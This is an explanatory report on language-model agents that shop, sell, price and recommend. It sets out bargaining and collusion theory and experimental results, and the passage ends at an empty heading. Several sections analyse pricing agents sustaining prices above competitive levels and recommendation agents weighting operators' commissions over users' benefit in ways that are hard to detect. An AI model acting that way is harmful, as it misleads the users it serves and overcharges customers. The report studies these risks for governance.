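# Language model agents that negotiate and recommend: strategic behaviour, collusion and governance

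## What these agents do, and for whom

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models, and at first people mostly asked them questions. Companies have since connected the models to shops, payment systems and mailboxes, so that the output can be an order, an offer or a price. An agent is a language model set up to take actions like these as well as answer questions. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Delegation means that the principal gives the agent a task and some authority to settle it.

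Economists and lawyers used these terms for people long before software agents existed. A principal who relies on an estate agent or a purchasing manager cannot watch every step, and the person doing the work may gain from a result the principal would not have chosen. Language models add to this difficulty because one model can act for millions of principals at the same time, and the other party may also be a language model, quite possibly the same one.

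### One purchase, three agents

Suppose Maria wants an espresso machine and will pay at most $400. She asks a buyer's agent to find a good one, negotiate the price down and pay for it. The shop has a seller's agent with instructions never to go below $320. Any price between those limits leaves both sides better off than no sale. The $80 between the limits is the surplus, which the deal will divide between Maria and the shop. Maria keeps $70 of it if the price is $330, but only $5 if the price is $395.

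Before bargaining over a machine, Maria's agent asks a platform's recommendation agent which one to buy. A recommendation agent is a model that selects, ranks or buys products for a user. Its principal is harder to identify, because it answers Maria, but the platform company wrote its instructions and may collect fees from the manufacturers whose machines appear in its results. The company has a conflict of interest if it gains from a choice that is worse for Maria.

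How much Maria notices depends on how much she has delegated. If she approves each step, she sees the offers and counteroffers. If she has authorised any deal under $400, she sees only that a machine arrived and that she was charged $395. The purchase looks like a success because it is within budget, and she can't tell from the outcome that a price of $330 was available.

Companies now sell or test products that handle every part of this purchase except the haggling. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* points out that most online sales happen at a fixed price, so a consumer's agent usually has nothing to bargain over. Advice and checkout have therefore reached the public well before negotiation.

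### Agents that shop and agents that sell

OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with Etsy, Shopify and Walmart among the participating merchants, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. An agent that shops at many stores needs a common way to look up products and place orders. Google announced such a standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, on 11 January 2026, together with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. According to PPC Land's *Google unveils shopping ads in AI Mode doubling down on conversational commerce*, the protocol lets an agent discover products, settle checkout parameters and complete the transaction without a custom connection to each merchant. Settling checkout parameters is very different from bargaining over the price. On the day of the announcement, Target and Walmart opened checkout inside the Gemini app and AI Mode,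 the conversational version of Google Search.

Google has kept adding apps in which Gemini can act. By 23 September 2026 it had named 27 partner apps, including the rental site apartments.com and the ticket seller SeatGeek, but *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google had not listed which countries or account types could connect to them. In early October, Google launched a more general errand-running agent for businesses, with its own email account. Later that month, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said consumers would get the same experience by the end of the year (Infobae, *Google prepara una experiencia de agentes unificados para los consumidores*, 2026). The potential audience is large, since the Gemini app had by then passed one billion monthly users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) also reports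 Pichai saying that, for AI in Search, Google builds the experience first, "followed by monetization."

On the selling side, agents are already common in customer service. More than one million businesses use Meta's Business Agent to deal with customers on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to IPA's *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*. OpenAI is testing ads in ChatGPT that take a user who clicks on them to a conversation with the advertiser's agent instead of to a web page. To build the agent, ChatGPT first crawls the company's website and writes a business profile with common customer questions, according to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*. The advertiser then adds instructions, a product feed, forms for collecting the customer's details, and connections to live business data. OpenAI therefore supplies both the buyer's assistant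 and the seller's agent in the same app.

*A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (Google, May 2026) describes a similar format, in which a "Chat" button inside an ad opens an agent that answers using the advertiser's website. Google's Direct Offers pilot, which has run since January 2026 with brands such as Chewy and Gap, is closer to negotiation. Google plans to let sellers upload their promotions, eligible products and limits, from which Gemini will assemble a deal for each search. The shopper can accept or decline the offer but cannot make a counter-offer. Even so, the seller has delegated part of a pricing decision to a model that reads the shopper's request.

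### Supplier negotiation and pricing

Bargaining over price is normal between firms, and some large buyers already let software settle routine terms with small suppliers. Practical Ecommerce lists places where a stronger language model "could theoretically" give its owner a measurable advantage: wholesale sourcing, freight marketplaces, procurement platforms, and consumer venues such as eBay offers and Facebook Marketplace. The list describes possible uses and is not evidence that language model agents handle much of this trade today.

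Airlines, hotels and sellers on online marketplaces have for years used software that changes prices automatically, usually by fixed rules ("stay one cent below the cheapest rival") or by a statistical estimate of demand. A language model could do the same job from a plain-English instruction such as "keep profits high over the year". A supervisor can read a fixed rule and work out its effect in advance, but such an instruction leaves open how the agent will reach the goal. Researchers have built pricing agents of this kind in simulated markets, and it is safer to treat them as experiments until sellers document their use in real shops.

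### Chatbots that carry advertising

Advertising in chatbots has moved faster than any of the above. OpenAI began a test in the United States on 9 February 2026 and published its rules in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only adults on the Free tier and the cheap Go tier see ads. The system chooses an ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to ads, so someone who asks about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. Each ad is labelled and appears separately from the answer. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from topics such as health and politics and gave advertisers only total views and clicks. Users on the Free tier can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

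ChatGPT's ads are no longer just a trial. By 31 August OpenAI reported ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). On 21 October it extended the ads to 26 more countries, for a total of 89, and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, adds that OpenAI had been testing the business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers since September.

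OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but outsiders would have to measure the answers to confirm this. OpenAI introduced bidding per click in May (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026), and it says that by the end of August most campaigns used either that or bidding optimised for an outcome. Its income therefore depends partly on how users respond to what they see. This gives the company something to gain if ads do change answers, though it does not show that any answer has changed.

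Google's position on advertising differs between its two main products. AI Mode has carried ads since May 2025. In late October 2026, Google extended them to ten more countries and began placing them in follow-up answers in the United States, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads*. Google also told advertisers that users click on sponsored and unpaid items in AI Mode's product lists at similar rates. This could mean that the ads are as useful as the other entries, or that users pay little attention to the ad label.

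Some of the ad formats Google was testing in May place ads very close to advice. When AI Mode lists recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip, the list can include a paid entry called a "Highlighted Answer", which is marked as sponsored. Gemini adds what Google calls an "independent AI explainer". In a related shopping format, Gemini explains why the advertiser's product may be the right choice. The same family of models therefore answers the shopper's question, assesses the advertised product and writes the argument for buying it.

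Google has also begun testing ads for people who connect other Google apps to AI Mode. In March it had said that these users would not see ads for the time being. According to the revised help page, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence*, ads will not draw directly on a user's Gmail inbox, but summaries and inferences from connected apps may help select them.

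In December 2025, AdWeek reported that Google was planning ads in its Gemini app. Dan Taylor, Google's vice-president for global ads, replied that the app had none and that there were "no current plans to change that", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google says there are ‘no plans’ to put ads* (2025). Rijo notes that Alphabet's results documents of October 2026 do not mention advertising in the app. On 1 December 2026, Fraga's *Google prepara anúncios no Gemini e pode usar conversas para segmentar publicidade* (2026) reported that Google was preparing the structure for such ads and might target them by the intentions that users reveal in conversation. It did not report a launch. The practice is spreading elsewhere, and AdExchanger's *Google’s AI Ad Losses Are Meta’s Gain* lists Microsoft's Bing AI Mode and Yahoo's Scout among the chatbots with ads in November.

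### An agent of the user's own

In all these products, the company that runs the recommendation agent also runs the platform. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose separating the two in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*. They describe a "user agent" that has no catalogue of its own and sells nothing. It sends a person's request to several competing platforms, collects one product and one sales explanation from each, and ranks them in a short list from which the person chooses.

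They tested the arrangement in a simulation built from Amazon reviews, with language models playing the users, platforms and user agent. For each simulated shopper, they held back one product that the real customer had bought and rated highly, then checked whether it came up for comparison. The product came up in roughly a fifth of cases when the shopper had to commit to a single platform first, and in nearly nine tenths when the user agent asked all the platforms. Most of that gain follows from the set-up, since a product missing from the chosen platform's catalogue can never come up. The simulation does not show whether real platforms would answer such an agent, given how much they earn from controlling the list.

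### Strategic behaviour and collusion

Designers of these agents have to account for how the other parties will respond. Behaviour is strategic when someone chooses an action based on how they expect others to respond. For example, a woman selling her bicycle would accept $200 but asks for $260 because she expects the buyer to haggle. The term describes a pattern in the choices and doesn't imply malice or, in a language model, consciousness.

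Collusion is strategic behaviour by which sellers gain at their customers' expense. In explicit collusion, they communicate and agree to raise prices or divide up a market. For example, two ice-cream vendors on the same beach might meet and promise not to sell a cone for less than $5.

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the level competition would produce by watching and responding to each other's prices, without communicating. Economists have an exact benchmark for that competitive level. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One owner raises her price by ten cents, and the other follows before lunch. Each has learned that the other matches any cut within the hour, so neither cuts, because doing so would win customers only briefly. An observer could not easily tell whether the stations were colluding or both passing on a rise in the wholesale price.

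Conventional pricing software reads and posts numbers. An agent that also reads and writes plain language can make an explicit agreement with a rival's agent if the two have a way to communicate. Whether the agents could talk to each other therefore matters in any experiment on pricing agents.

### Three problems for governance

Maria's purchase can go wrong if her agent is the weaker bargainer. In Project Deal, an internal experiment at the AI company Anthropic, 69 employees let agents buy and sell their real belongings, some using the stronger Opus model and others the smaller Haiku. Practical Ecommerce reports that Opus agents earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase, in a market where the median price was about $12. People represented by the weaker model were often about as satisfied as the others. One staff marketplace is limited evidence about trade in general, but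 better models tend to cost more, so the conditions for unequal bargaining power already exist elsewhere. Rijo reports that from 9 October 2026 free Gemini accounts kept access to only the lightest of three models, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon went to paying consumers only.

Coordination against third parties differs because the agents' own principals may be content with it. If the pricing agents of two shops both keep the espresso machine at $400, each has done well for its shop. Maria, who is not the principal of either agent, pays the higher price. Neither a duty of loyalty to the principal nor a better seller's agent would protect her, and the better agent might sustain the high price more reliably.

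Advice bent towards whoever pays puts the harm back between Maria and an agent she relies on. A label on the ad helps if the payment is visible at the point where she reads the recommendation, and it may not be. IPA describes how the magazine TIME prepares articles for AI systems to read, including sponsored information that brands pay for. Once a chatbot has blended such a text into a recommendation, the original "sponsored" label can disappear. (Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked the material.)

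Persuasive product descriptions can also skew an agent's advice, even when no one pays its operator. Hong and colleagues had some simulated platforms describe products in confident, selectively positive language, without inventing any facts. The user agent ranked those platforms first 73–78% of the time, compared with a third under an even split. When the agent recorded whether each platform's earlier claims had proved accurate after purchase, those platforms' share of first places fell to 36–41%, and shoppers bought the held-back product more often.

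## What economic theory predicts

Economists had models of bargaining, pricing and paid advice long before software could do these things. The people in these models know exactly what they want and never miscalculate, so a language model may well behave differently. The economic models are still useful as a benchmark. For example, a price of $377 for Maria's espresso machine is hard to judge without knowing what two careful bargainers would have agreed on.

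### Dividing the surplus

Let p be the price, c the seller's cost (the lowest price the seller would accept) and v the buyer's value (the most the buyer would pay). The seller's share of the surplus is

(p − c)/(v − c)

and the buyer gets the rest. In Maria's purchase c is $320 and v is $400. At a price of $330 the shop's share is 10/80, or 0.125, and at $395 it is about 0.94. A share above 1 means that the buyer's agent has paid more than its principal's limit. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, use the same ratio minus one half, so that zero marks an even split.

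Comparing agents requires the proportion of deals closed as well as the share, because the share describes only deals that close. Suppose one seller's agent always holds out for 80% of the $80 and closes half its sales, while another settles for 50% and closes all of them. The first earns an average of $32 per customer and the second earns $40.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out how two careful bargainers would split the surplus if they took turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay costs both of them something. Each side's patience is a number d between 0 and 1: a dollar of surplus agreed in the next round is worth d dollars now, so a side with d = 0.9 loses a tenth of its gain with every round that passes. Rubinstein proved that only one division is possible if neither side believes threats that the other would not carry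 out. The party that makes the first offer gets

(1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

where d1 is its own patience and d2 is the other side's.

Suppose the shop makes the first offer, and its patience is 0.9 while Maria's is 0.8. Let x be the share the shop keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share Maria keeps when she makes it. The shop needs to leave Maria only as much as she would get by refusing and making her own offer a round later, so 1 − x = 0.8y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = 0.9x. The two equations give x = 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. The shop asks $377.14, and Maria accepts at once because she would gain nothing by waiting.

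Making the first offer helps a little. If Maria made it instead of the shop, the price would be $371.43. Patience matters much more. If Maria were as patient as the shop is now, and the shop as patient as Maria, the price would drop to $348.57 with the shop still making the first offer. When both sides are equally patient, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of 1/(1 + d). Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, points out that this advantage disappears as d approaches 1. At d = 0.99, the share is 50.25%.

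The condition about threats does a lot of the work. Ray shows that without it any division at all could be an equilibrium. Maria could announce that she will never pay more than $330, and a shop that believed her would sell at $330. Rubinstein's condition excludes this, since a Maria who met a firm offer of $335 would rather take it than wait. But an agent can have instructions that really do forbid any price above $330. If the shop knows about them, the threat is credible and the shop's best choice is to sell. (The shop can bind its own agent in the same way, of course, and two agents with incompatible limits will never trade.)

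Language models have no obvious d. Deng and colleagues had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain with each other, and told some of them that they were busy and wanted a quick deal. They then used the prices to infer the patience that would explain them. This method is reasonable, but its results depend on how one assumes delay hurts each side. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round costs each side a fixed sum. The opener then takes the whole surplus if its cost per round is lower, and otherwise gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost. This version implies that two agents paying a fraction of a cent per message would divide Maria's $80 according to whose messages were cheaper, which is hard to believe. The safer prediction, from the percentage version, is that a side's share rises with its patience and doesn't depend on the size of the surplus.

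### Why worthwhile deals fail

Rubinstein's bargainers know each other's limits. Maria and the shop don't, so each has a reason to exaggerate, which can prevent worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied bargaining in which each side knows its own limit but only the range in which the other's may lie. They proved that if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible, no rules can bring about every worthwhile trade and also keep both sides willing to take part, unless an outsider pays a subsidy.

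For example, suppose the shop's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $300 and $400. Both sides submit a sealed price, and if the buyer's bid is at least the shop's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from Chatterjee and Samuelson, a shop with a cost of $320 asks about $338, and a buyer willing to pay $340 bids $335. They fail to trade, although both would have gained from trading at $330.

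With these strategies, the shop sells the machine only if the buyer's value exceeds the shop's cost by at least $25. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure produces a larger total gain on average in this case. Their result implies that about 44% of the worthwhile trades fail. These trades would have produced the smallest gains, so the parties still capture 84% of the possible surplus.

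A natural remedy is to reward honesty by having both sides report their limits to a broker. If they trade, the buyer pays the shop's reported cost and the shop receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can improve its price by lying, because its own report affects only whether the trade happens. But the shop receives more than the buyer pays, and the broker must cover the difference, which is the entire surplus. In the example, this subsidy averages $16.67 per encounter, including encounters in which no trade is worthwhile, and equals the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated.

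The theorem has exceptions. If everyone knows that the buyer's value must be above the shop's cost, a fixed price between the two works. When the ranges of possible values and costs overlap, the theorem is still the usual starting point. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) builds on it to study deals that cover several assets.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to every bargaining procedure, so a more capable language model can't escape it by haggling more cleverly. Their result assumes that bargainers exploit whatever the other side doesn't know. An agent that simply reveals the worst price its principal would accept may close deals that such bargainers would lose, though probably at a worse price for its principal. A high rate of agreement between agents therefore doesn't prove that either one bargained well.

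### A market with four sellers

In pricing, sellers compete with each other, and the customer can only buy or decline. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market that is standard in this research, but with four sellers rather than the usual two. The study compared four low-cost models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) and found that they differed widely in how far they colluded.

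Each seller offers one product, which costs 1 to make, and all four set their prices at the same moment in every round. The fraction of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₃)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₄)/0.25) + 1]

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 at the end of the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 describes how much customers care about differences between the products other than price; with a smaller number, they would switch sellers more readily. Seller 1's profit for the round is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

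The competitive (Nash) price is 1.331. At that price, no seller can gain by changing its own price alone, and nearly all customers buy. The monopoly price, which maximises the four sellers' combined profit, is 2.054. At that price, almost a quarter of customers buy nothing. Lee doesn't tell the agents the formula, so they have to discover these prices from their own sales.

| Situation | Price | Share of customers | Profit per round |
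|---|---|---|---|
| All four at the competitive price | 1.331 | 24.6% each | 0.0815 each |
| All four at the monopoly price | 2.054 | 19.1% each | 0.2011 each |
| One seller undercuts the monopoly price | 1.605 | 58.7% | 0.355 |
| Its three rivals in that round | 2.054 | 9.7% each | 0.103 each |

The collusion index places average profit on a scale between the first two rows:

index = (average profit − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815)

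If all four sellers charge 1.60, each earns about 0.143 and the index is 0.51. The index can mislead when prices are too high. If all four charge 3.00, most customers buy nothing, each seller earns about 0.034, and the index falls to −0.40, although prices are far higher than a profit-maximising cartel would set. Lee therefore also reports an index of prices, which would be 2.3 in this case.

### When high prices last

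Each seller has an incentive to undercut the monopoly price. In Lee's example, a seller who drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.054 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20. The most profitable price for that seller, calculated from the demand formula, is about 1.605, which earns about 0.355.

Whether it is worth doing depends on what happens next. Suppose that the other three respond by charging the competitive price for ever. The undercutter gains 0.154 once and then loses about 0.120 in every later round. Let d now be the weight a seller gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the high price is worth 0.2011/(1 − d) in total, and undercutting is worth 0.355 + 0.0815·d/(1 − d). The high price is therefore at least as good if

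d ≥ (0.355 − 0.2011)/(0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56.

This threshold is easy to meet. A business that discounts the future at 10% a year and changes its prices daily has a d of about 0.9997, so impatience alone would hardly ever break up such an arrangement. Slow detection makes the arrangement more fragile. If the rivals need five rounds to notice and react, the undercutter collects 0.355 five times and the threshold rises to 0.89. The same calculation for a two-seller version of this market gives a threshold of about 0.39. Four sellers who settle for a price of 1.60 need a d of only about 0.26.

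A patient group of sellers could sustain many different prices, including the competitive one. Results of this kind, called folk theorems, show that collusion is possible but give little help in predicting whether four sellers who can't talk will settle on a common price, or whether each will guess correctly how the others would punish a cut. Simple learning programs can arrive at high prices and punishments for cuts by trial and error. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes an influential simulation in which two copies of one program learned to answer a price cut with a much larger cut of their own. The threat of retaliation kept prices high.

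### High prices without a threat

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high without punishment, so regulators can't always detect collusion by looking for punishment in a program's behaviour. Their main model has two sellers and a simpler kind of demand than Lee's. The cheaper seller gets every customer, equal prices split the market, and customers will pay anything up to 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1, and competition pushes the price almost to zero.

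The first seller uses a learning program with a no-regret guarantee, which means that after many rounds its average profit is practically as good as if it had charged the best single price throughout. Many standard programs have this sensible property. The second seller draws its price at random each day from a fixed probability distribution and never looks at its rival's behaviour, so it can't punish its rival.

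Suppose first that the second seller is equally likely to pick any price between 0 and 1. If the learner charges x, it is cheaper with probability 1 − x and earns x(1 − x) on average. This is highest at x = 0.5, so the learner settles on that price and earns 0.25 on average. The random seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and so earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

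A different price list works better. The second seller can charge the full price of 1 on about 37% of days and spread its other prices so that the learner would earn the same from any price between about 0.37 and 1. A tiny adjustment at the top of that range makes a price just under 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then serves all customers on the days when its rival charges 1. On the other days the second seller is cheaper and sells at about 0.58 on average. Each seller earns about 0.37 per day, and the average price is 2/e, or about 0.74 of the monopoly price, where e is the same constant as in the demand formula.

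The second seller has no reason to lower all its prices, because the learner would adapt and lower its own. The learner has no better reply to the random prices it observes. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that the two are in equilibrium if the learner has a slightly stronger guarantee called no-swap-regret, which means it could not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one price with some other price. If both sellers used such learners, prices would fall to the competitive level, so the high price comes from pairing a learner with a seller that randomises its prices.

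The term "near-monopoly" needs qualification. The figure of 0.74 comes from numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices, and it applies when the second seller chooses its list well. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a much weaker result for any second seller that does at least as well as random pricing. That seller is guaranteed only about 1% of the monopoly revenue, although this fraction stays fixed while the competitive price shrinks towards zero. The main model also has only two sellers and assumes that the total number of sales never falls as prices rise, which also holds in a version with smoother demand. The theorem does not apply directly to language models because they come with no guarantee against regret.

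In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) accepts the original paper's mathematics but objects to its title. He argues that collusion takes at least two willing parties, and here the learner is only responding as well as it can to the prices it faces. It would behave the same way if it were the only seller in a market with that pattern of demand. He considers the second seller's behaviour non-competitive, and warns that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from a naive one. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the original paper, makes a related point in Quanta Magazine: "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb."

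If tacit collusion means that sellers watch and respond to each other's prices, Hartline is right that the term does not apply here, because only one of these sellers watches prices. "Supracompetitive" describes the outcome without implying a joint scheme. The customer pays the same whichever term is used, and a rule against programmed retaliation would not help her.

### Advice with a commission attached

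The theory of paid advice is much simpler. Suppose Maria's recommendation agent has narrowed her search to two espresso machines. Net of price, machine A is worth $60 to her and machine B is worth $48. The platform earns a commission of $4 if she buys A and $28 if she buys B.

Let the agent rank each machine by Maria's gain plus w times the commission. The weight w is the amount of Maria's benefit, in dollars, that the agent will sacrifice for one more dollar of commission. Machine A scores 60 + 4w and machine B scores 48 + 28w. With w = 0.4 the scores are 61.6 and 59.2, and Maria gets the better machine. With w = 0.6 they are 62.4 and 64.8, and she gets the worse one. The choice flips at

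w = (60 − 48)/(28 − 4) = 0.5,

which is her loss divided by the extra commission.

The commission has no effect on this purchase below that point, and above it Maria loses the full $12. An auditor who tests the agent on one pair of machines could therefore see perfect advice from an agent that gives commission a substantial weight. Keeping the machines the same and varying the payment would be more informative. If the agent picks A when B pays $20 more and picks B when it pays $30 more, w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The auditor doesn't need to find w in the code or instructions. It may not appear there, because an operator that trains an agent to increase revenue could create such a weight without writing it down.

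Over many purchases, the harm grows faster than the weight. Suppose the worse machine always pays $24 more, and the gap in value to the user is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. With w = 0.25, the agent gives the wrong advice whenever the gap is below $6. This happens in 15% of purchases and costs the user an average of $3 when it does, or 45 cents averaged over all purchases. With w = 0.5, both the share of wrong advice and the average loss double, to 30% and $6, so the cost per purchase quadruples to $1.80. A small bias mostly affects choices between products that are nearly equally good, which makes it hard for users to notice.

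The fear of losing customers could keep w down, much as the fear of retaliation keeps a cartel's price up, but only if customers find out that they were steered. Maria owns machine B, which makes decent coffee, and she never learns how much she would have liked A. If the platform expects to earn $200 from her in future and there is a 5% chance that she notices and leaves, steering her to B costs it $10 on average and brings in an extra $24. Honest advice would be more profitable only if that chance exceeded 12%.

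## Experiments in which agents bargain with each other

An outsider watching a real sale can't see limits like Maria's $400 and the shop's $320. Researchers who let agents bargain with each other therefore set the limits themselves. They tell one agent the most it may pay and the other the least it may accept, then let the two exchange messages until they agree or give up. Because they know both limits, they can calculate each side's gain exactly, count the worthwhile deals that failed, and identify every deal that left a principal worse off than no deal. They can also repeat the same negotiation many times with a different model on one side.

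Part of what makes bargaining hard is finding out what the principal wants, and an agent with an assigned limit doesn't have to do this. Maria may not know her own limit until she sees the machine, and she might pay $30 more for a quieter one. The agents also usually meet only once, so they risk nothing by bluffing and can't build trust by dealing fairly. A shop that tricks Maria, by contrast, may lose her next purchase and her friends' purchases.

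### A first test of Rubinstein's prediction

Deng and colleagues published their comparison with bargaining theory in July 2024. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra planned in private and sent each other only offers, acceptances and refusals. When neither agent knew the other's limit, they closed about 92% of the worthwhile deals. The average price was within 8.7% of the surplus from the midpoint between the limits, which would be about $7 in Maria's case. Theorists have derived a ceiling of about 74% on the share of worthwhile deals closed in related models with fully strategic bargainers. The comparison is loose because those models assume that each side knows the range of the other's possible limits, but it fits the idea that agents lose fewer deals when they use secrecy less.

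In a further test, each agent knew the other's limit, as in Rubinstein's model. Deng and colleagues held the buyer's value constant and varied the seller's cost. The seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts, and the seller gained from making the first offer. The constant share is only weak evidence for the theory, because an agent that always aimed for a little over half would produce the same result without considering the cost of delay. Deng and colleagues also inferred the agents' patience from the prices, so the size of the share was almost bound to fit the theory.

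In early trials, the agents tended to treat the minimum price as a target they could compromise on, so Deng and colleagues had to repeat in the instructions that it was absolute.

### A benchmark with patience written in

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave the agents explicit numerical values for patience, which let the researchers predict the split from theory. They tested nine models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI; Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google; and Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba. They ran 9,840 negotiations in total. In the main block of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

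The buyer in these negotiations is a firm that resells goods at $60 a unit, and the seller makes them for $30. They bargain over the number of units and a single total payment. The buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. An extra unit earns $30 if it sells and loses $30 if it doesn't, so the best order equals the median demand, which is 80 or 40 units. If demand follows a bell curve, the surplus to divide is about $2,160 when the best order is 80 units and $960 when it is 40.

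A buyer with high demand has a reason to pose as one with low demand, because the seller would then expect less money. Liang and Xu's benchmark, taken largely from a 2015 model by Feng and colleagues, is an equilibrium that allows for such posing. Each side makes the best offer it can, given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs logically after every offer. If the seller opens, it proposes a contract just good enough for a high-demand buyer to accept at once. A low-demand buyer refuses, which reveals its demand to the seller, and makes a counteroffer in round two. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. Bargaining in the benchmark therefore lasts 1.25 rounds on average.

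The agents took 2.98 rounds on average and agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. They captured 95.4% of the available surplus before accounting for delay, but only 66% after the assigned delay penalties, compared with 96% in the benchmark. That loss depends entirely on the assigned patience values, some of which penalise delay severely, and real agents exchange a round of messages in seconds.

Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint of 40 and 80, which suits neither buyer. This suggests that they were not following the equilibrium strategy, which is to propose an order that only one of the two buyers would accept.

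### When the providers swap roles

Liang and Xu then had the three strongest models bargain with each other in 1,440 negotiations. Each model bought in half of its negotiations and sold in the other half. If two models bargained equally well, the buyer's share would be the same whichever of them was buying, so a change in that share when they swap roles measures the difference in how well they bargain. The table combines these results with those from each model bargaining against a copy of itself.

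| Seller | Buyer's share, GPT-5.2 buying | Buyer's share, Gemini 3 Pro buying | Buyer's share, Qwen3-Max buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

When Gemini 3 Pro bought from GPT-5.2, it received 54.3% of the surplus. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 received 43.0% as the buyer, 11.3 percentage points less than Gemini had. The corresponding difference was 7.3 points between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, and 17.8 points between Gemini and Qwen3-Max.

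Liang and Xu describe Qwen3-Max as the weakest seller of the three models, and it kept the smallest share against every buyer. But the table also shows that, as a buyer, it took the largest share against every seller, so a firm would have no reason, based on these figures, to avoid using it for purchasing alone. A single ranking of models by bargaining strength would hide this difference. Testing each model against itself would hide it too, because Qwen3-Max's 91.4% share as a buyer in that test reflects how much its copy gave away as a seller.

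When two models from the same provider bargained, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. GPT-5-mini received 35.2% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 received 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Anthropic's Project Deal also compared models from a single provider, and Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents whether buying or selling.

### Why the prompted patience mattered so much

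Liang and Xu told both agents each side's patience, which, as in Rubinstein's model, is the number by which the value of a profit is multiplied after each round. By round three, a profit of $1,000 is worth $160 to a buyer with a patience of 0.4 and $810 to a seller with a patience of 0.9. The buyer therefore has a strong reason to accept a poor offer early, and the seller, who knows this, has a reason to make one.

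In negotiations between copies of the same model, buyers received 70.9% of the surplus when they were more patient than sellers (0.9 against 0.4) and 40.2% when these values were reversed. The benchmark predicts about 91% and 13%, so the results shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split. Among the strongest models from different providers, patience changed the buyer's share by about 35 percentage points, roughly twice the largest change from swapping roles.

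Liang and Xu also report that four factors (patience, the buyer's demand, who opened, and the model's tier) together explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation, or almost 14 of the 15 percentage points. They did not include the model's provider among the four, although Qwen buyers averaged a 70% share against their own copies and OpenAI buyers 40%, a gap about as large as the effect of patience.

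A firm can set an agent's patience in its prompt, which it can't do with a human negotiator. Liang and Xu therefore varied the patience stated in the prompt separately from how much the principal actually loses by waiting, and checked which prompt earned the principal most. When the principal's true patience was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt gave that figure, but five did better as buyers with a lower one. GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more per negotiation when its prompt understated the principal's patience as 0.7. When the true figure was 0.7, seven models earned more as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9.

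These gains depend on the other agent receiving the number as a fact, which is unusual. A supplier might not believe a buyer who merely claimed to be in no hurry, and Liang and Xu did not test cases where patience was hidden or in doubt. They also ran 540 negotiations without mentioning discounting. Bargaining took longer, but the providers ranked in the same order, so the differences between them don't depend on the formula.

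### What weaker agents lose

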